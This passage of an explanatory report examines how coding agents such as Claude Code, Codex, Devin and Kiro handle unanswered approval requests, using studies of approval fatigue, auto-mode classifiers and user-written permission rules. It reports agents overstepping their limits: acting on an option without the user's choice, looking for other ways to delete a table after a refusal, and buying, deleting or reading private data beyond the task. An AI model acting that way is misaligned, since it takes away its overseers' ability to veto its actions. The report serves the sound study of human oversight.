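Software can also mistake things other than silence for an answer. A user of Rebel, another AI assistant, reported in *Agent proceeds with option B without waiting for explicit user choice* that the agent offered three options in ordinary text and went ahead with the second before the user could reply. The software had sent the agent an automatic message telling it to continue, and the agent seems to have taken this as approval. Some Claude Code users complained to Thariq that when they clicked on the program's window to bring it to the front, the click also selected an answer, which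 they hadn't intended.

### Refusals that nobody made

Silence can also become a decision when an agent halts to ask permission. According to a copy of Anthropic's developer documentation on docs-jaan-to.pages.dev, the developer's program must respond to a permission request within 60 seconds, or "Claude will assume the request was denied and try a different ...". The copy is probably out of date, because Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes execution as paused until the program returns a response.

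Assuming that silence means no keeps the customer table safe, but the agent may redesign the migration around a refusal when the user was only at dinner. It might also look for another way to remove the table, and the user would still be away when it sent its next request. If the agent were told that nobody had answered, it would have a reason to wait until morning.

In November 2026, Anthropic added a stricter form of halting to Claude Code, a setting called `denyInsteadOfPrompting` that is off unless a user or an organization turns it on (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, it keeps a session going when nobody is there to answer. Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise wait for permission and carries on with whatever else it can do. This amounts to halt-by-default with a timeout of zero. Actions that don't need a person's approval, for instance because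 an allow rule covers them, still run.

The same setting handles the other kinds of request differently. It removes AskUserQuestion, so the agent can't ask the user to choose between two designs and has to make the choice itself or work around it. It also removes the tool for leaving planning mode, so an agent that starts a session in that mode can read and plan but can't begin to edit. A user who turns the setting on to prevent dangerous actions therefore also gives the agent more freedom over design.

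A project's files can't turn this setting on, and Tsukuboshi notes that the question timer also works only from a user's personal settings. Users often download projects that other people wrote, so this restriction keeps those people from choosing how the agent treats a user's silence. The restriction doesn't protect users if Anthropic changes the default, as it did on July 1.

### Which requests get which rule

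These are the rules for unanswered requests in the products above, going by their makers' latest descriptions or, for Codex, by Mercer's.

| Product | Type of request | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | Plan | Proceeds after 30 seconds, unless the user has chosen to make it wait |
| Jules | Plan | Proceeds after a timer if the user has navigated away |
| Claude Code | Question | Waits, unless the user has opted in to a timeout |
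| Codex | Question | Can resolve automatically if the model has set a time limit |
| Cursor | Question | Waits, since version 3.10 |
| Claude Code | Permission | Waits, unless the user has chosen automatic refusal |

Plans get the most permissive rules, and permission requests get the strictest. Companies have disagreed most about questions, and Anthropic changed its mind within days. This may be partly because questions vary so much. One user in the discussion with Thariq observed that AskUserQuestion covers authorization, missing information and preferences, and that these shouldn't all have the same timeout.

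If an agent gets no reply about what to call a new column, it can pick a name, and the user can change it later. If it gets no reply about which time zone the old system used, it should look for the answer elsewhere or work on something else, because a wrong guess could put the wrong date on thousands of bills. If it asked whether to delete the customer table, it still needs approval from someone with the authority to give it, even after 60 seconds without a reply.

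It is difficult for a harness to sort questions this way because the model writes them in ordinary language. The model also decides whether to ask before the deletion or attempt it and trigger a permission prompt. If questions time out and permission prompts don't, that choice can determine whether the request times out.

Commands are easier to sort than questions. In Claude Code, a user can write an *ask rule*, which makes the harness request permission for matching commands even if an allow rule also covers them. There are exceptions, such as when a hook approves the command for the user. Suppose a question timed out and the model decided that the old table could be deleted. If the user had written an ask rule for commands that delete tables, the harness would normally still wait for the user's approval before running the deletion.

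## Measurements of people approving AI agents' actions

An ask rule requires an agent to get the user's approval before an action such as deleting a customer table, but it protects the table only if the user notices what the command would do. In 2026, companies and researchers published figures on how people answer such requests. Almost all the figures come from people who were present and answered, so they are good evidence about unread approvals and approval fatigue, but only indirect evidence about what happens when the user doesn't respond.

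### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor. The testers knew it as a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code in it. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

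Anthropic also tested the same commands in *auto mode*, a setting in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode did alone. The testers were least useful where auto mode failed, stopping 5% of the commands it missed compared with 15% of those it stopped.

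This test counted only misses, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

It is hard to know whether real users would do better or worse than the testers. The testers had nothing of their own to lose and could reasonably assume the test environment was disposable. An engineer looking after a live customer database has much more reason to read a command before approving it. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas many dangerous commands in real use look routine.

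Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, which also promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents working for longer. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check whether they happened to be ones the classifier handles well. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from Anthropic employees' real sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people stop paying attention to constant prompts, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

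These doubts apply more to the 89% figure than to the comparison. If real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

When users catch so few harmful requests, blocking a request that nobody answers can prevent more harm than having someone review it. Suppose agents make 100 harmful requests, and users answer 80 in time and catch 13.6% of those, or about 11. Under proceed-by-default, users stop only those 11. Under halt-by-default, the 20 unanswered requests are blocked too, for a total of 31. Under wait-for-answer, users eventually answer the other 20 and catch about three, for a total of 14. Halting does no better than waiting if the agent asks again once the user is back.

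### Does scrutiny fall, or do the reviewers differ?

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains some of this drop. Auto mode's performance stayed about the same, so the later commands weren't noticeably harder for the classifier to recognize.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. A tester who clicks quickly reaches a command placed after 50 prompts sooner than one who reads each prompt, and a slow reader may never reach it.

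A change in the mix of testers could lower the catch rate even if nobody's attention changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful testers catch 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 4%. An early group that is half careful and half hasty would catch 17%, while a late group with only one careful tester in 26 would catch 5%. That mix is extreme, but a milder version could account for part of the drop. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by giving everyone the same number of prompts and placing the dangerous one at random.

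*Habituation at the Gate* follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code) from agents including Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. They wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone.

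The study's main weakness is that it did not measure whether the agents' code improved. All four agents received updates during the year, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but each reviewer gained experience as the months passed, so the two effects are hard to separate. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

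The median time from a pull request's opening to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. A growing backlog is one likely reason, since a pull request usually stays open until somebody deals with it, much like a request under wait-for-answer.

If scrutiny does fall with each request, asking about fewer actions could catch more of the harmful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. The reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions when sent every action, and 42% when sent only the riskiest-looking 64%. Turan states that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue.

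If fatigue accounted for the whole drop, Anthropic's figures would give a rough condition for this to work. Suppose a harmful request is equally likely to come anywhere in a run of 100. A user who sees all 100 catches 17% of harmful requests in the first half and 5% in the second, or 11% on average. If the harness asks only about the 50 that look riskiest and lets the rest run, the user catches 17% of the harmful requests among those 50. The user then catches more overall only if those 50 include more than about two-thirds of all the harmful requests. A harness that can't sort requests that well should keep asking about everything or use another kind of check.

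### What a 97% approval rate can and can't mean

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported 93%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports data from one week of sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The agent asked permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of those requests.

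The approval rate alone doesn't show that many users are clicking by reflex, though Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests it and may be right. For example, two users who each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, could both have an approval rate of 97%. One reads everything and rejects all 10 harmful requests, plus 20 harmless ones because they would rather do something another way. The other reads nothing and rejects 30 at random, which on average stops less than one of the harmful requests.

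The rate can indicate inattention only if more than 3% of requests should have been denied. Usage data don't show what the true share is, and it could easily be lower. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models were irreversible, but the estimate covers different products and relied on an AI model's judgment. The tester study is more informative because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous.

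Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. Plans are easier to read than shell commands, but they may also be wrong more often, and a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore depends on both how closely people look and how often there is something to object to.

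People sometimes choose to scrutinize an agent's actions lightly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, as well as on time and fatigue. Approving a command that lists files without reading it twice is a sensible use of attention, but a request to delete the customer table may appear in the same box with the same button.

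### Turning the requests off

Users who tire of approving requests can turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow everything run through a program such as Python, which can do nearly anything the user can.

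OpenAI has seen the same behavior. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the friction of approving actions in Codex leads some people to switch to a mode with no enforced limits, and others to write very broad rules. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had set the harness to always allow a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections turned off.

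All of these users started with a rule that blocks any action they don't approve, and switched to one that lets the agent act without asking. The new rule is more permissive than proceeding by default, because users get no chance to veto an action before it happens. A halting rule must therefore be judged partly by how many people abandon it. In the example of 100 harmful requests, halting by default stopped 31 and proceeding by default stopped 11. If users had bypassed the prompts for a quarter of the requests, halting would have stopped about 23. It would lose its advantage only if they bypassed nearly two-thirds, assuming that nobody bypasses prompts when the default is to proceed.

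Anthropic recommends bypassing approval in isolated containers and virtual machines, where a bad command can do little damage. The 25% figure doesn't separate those sessions from ones with access to a live database. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had set actions to run without approval. Those cases can't show how much riskier bypassing is, because nobody knows what share of all sessions ran without approval.

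Experienced users may also be replacing approval of each action with monitoring. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which would make it a voluntary form of management by exception.

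That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to give the agent missing information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither category measures how many harmful actions people stopped. Someone who approves nothing in advance also has more occasions to interrupt. A user who has left for the day can't interrupt at all, because interrupting requires watching the agent.

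### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic responded to both problems by changing Claude Code's default permission mode. Auto mode began as an opt-in preview on March 24, 2026, and became available to all users on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From August 14, new sessions on several paid plans started in auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for all terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions.

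In auto mode, the classifier reviews the riskier actions, but not edits within the project or file reads. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. It still prompts the user for any action covered by an explicit ask rule, such as one for deleting tables.

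Like other standing permissions, this default resembles automatic pension enrollment more than an approval timeout, because the user's silence doesn't approve any particular deletion. Silence did matter once, on August 14, when Anthropic switched users to auto mode, with a notice, if they had never set a default. Among these users, those who had left the setting alone because they liked approving each action were indistinguishable from those who had never found it. Anthropic didn't switch anyone whose default was pinned, and it showed some people who had chosen another default a one-time question about switching.

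The number of people who switched back does not appear to be public. The pension studies suggest that many people will keep the new default, but changing modes in Claude Code takes a keystroke, so effort is a weaker reason to stay than it was for employees who had to fill in a form. Anthropic could find out from its own records by following people who joined just before and just after August 14, as Madrian and Shea did with new employees. It would need to follow them for more than a few weeks and separate those who returned to approving actions from those who went on to bypass every check.

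Anthropic does offer some evidence on harm from before the change. Among sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the tester study because an AI model graded the harm, users had picked their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if that mode were no safer.

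Kiro, by contrast, leaves its new automated review, introduced in November, off until the user turns it on. In a week of use inside Amazon, about 30% of actions went to the review, which passed about 2% of those on to the user. That is about six requests per 1,000 actions, plus any that users' own rules required, compared with 158 in the earlier sample. The Kiro figures don't measure whether people read those six more carefully.

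### People who wrote their own rules

Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, errands and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other 7 went beyond it, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

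One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model had already cleared eight actions as fitting the request, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model clears some actions | Users' own rules |
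|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests for overreaching actions approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the second group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

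The rules did little because most of them left the decision until the agent asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Choosing "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no useful ones, though participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

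It is unclear why people with their own rules approved more, and Yan's experiment wasn't designed to find out. They saw requests only in categories they had marked "ask", so the 66.8% figure leaves out many of the people most opposed to, say, reading private messages, who had already blocked it. That can't be the whole explanation, because even with blocked categories included, 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the first. Perhaps people assumed their rules had already screened out the bad requests.

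An "overreaching" action also isn't necessarily harmful. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved and many travelers would welcome. Without it, the approval rates are 32% for people asked to approve every action and 61% for people with their own rules, so the gap doesn't depend on the call.

Yan recruited some participants later and assigned all of them to the rules group, which weakens the randomization. Among the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom were in that group, the gap was similar at 25 points. The day was scripted, and nobody's money or messages were at stake. People may also have leaned toward "ask" because the four categories were so broad that "allow" and "never" both seemed too sweeping. A rule about one recipient or one folder might be easier to commit to.

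In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, while testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks and participants were too different to isolate a cause, but Yan's participants had several advantages. They read plain descriptions of what would happen instead of commands, seven of their 18 requests were suspect instead of one in a whole session, and they had no coding task to finish. The 13.6% is therefore not a fixed limit on what human reviewers can catch.

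The ask rule for deleting tables has the weakness Yan found. It ensures that someone decides, but they may be tired or in a hurry when they do. A user who is certain that no agent should ever delete a customer table would do better with a deny rule.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned users to agents that either proceed or halt when an approval request goes unanswered. The closest experiments varied the timing or content of approval requests. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that asked for confirmation either at chosen points during a task or only at the end. Checking along the way reduced task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval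 screens, which differed in how much they showed about an action and its consequences. Yan suggested letting reversible actions proceed after a short countdown unless the user cancels, but did not test this.

In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight participants said that being able to take control of an agent at any time left them unsure when to check on it. This bears on veto windows, because a right to interrupt may be of little use unless a request tells people when to look. The sample was very small, though.

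Someone was there to answer in all of these studies, so they can't show how many requests people would leave unanswered under each rule, or whether knowing the rule would change how carefully people read. The estimate that halting by default stops 31 harmful actions and proceeding by default stops 11 depends on the same 80 requests getting answers of the same quality under both rules. If actions proceed by default, users might catch more than 11 by saving their attention for the few requests that look dangerous, or they might stop reading requests and catch none.

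Anthropic switched on the question timer for about two days in July. This might have provided a natural experiment, but no outcome figures from those days appear to be public, and many users didn't know the timer existed.

A proper test would run for weeks in people's own work and show the timeout rule on every request. It would include a few harmless commands that look dangerous, and record when each request reached the user, when they opened it and what they did. The results would also have to include people who turned the requests off. Otherwise, halting the agent when no one answers would look safer than it is, because the users it annoyed most would be missing.
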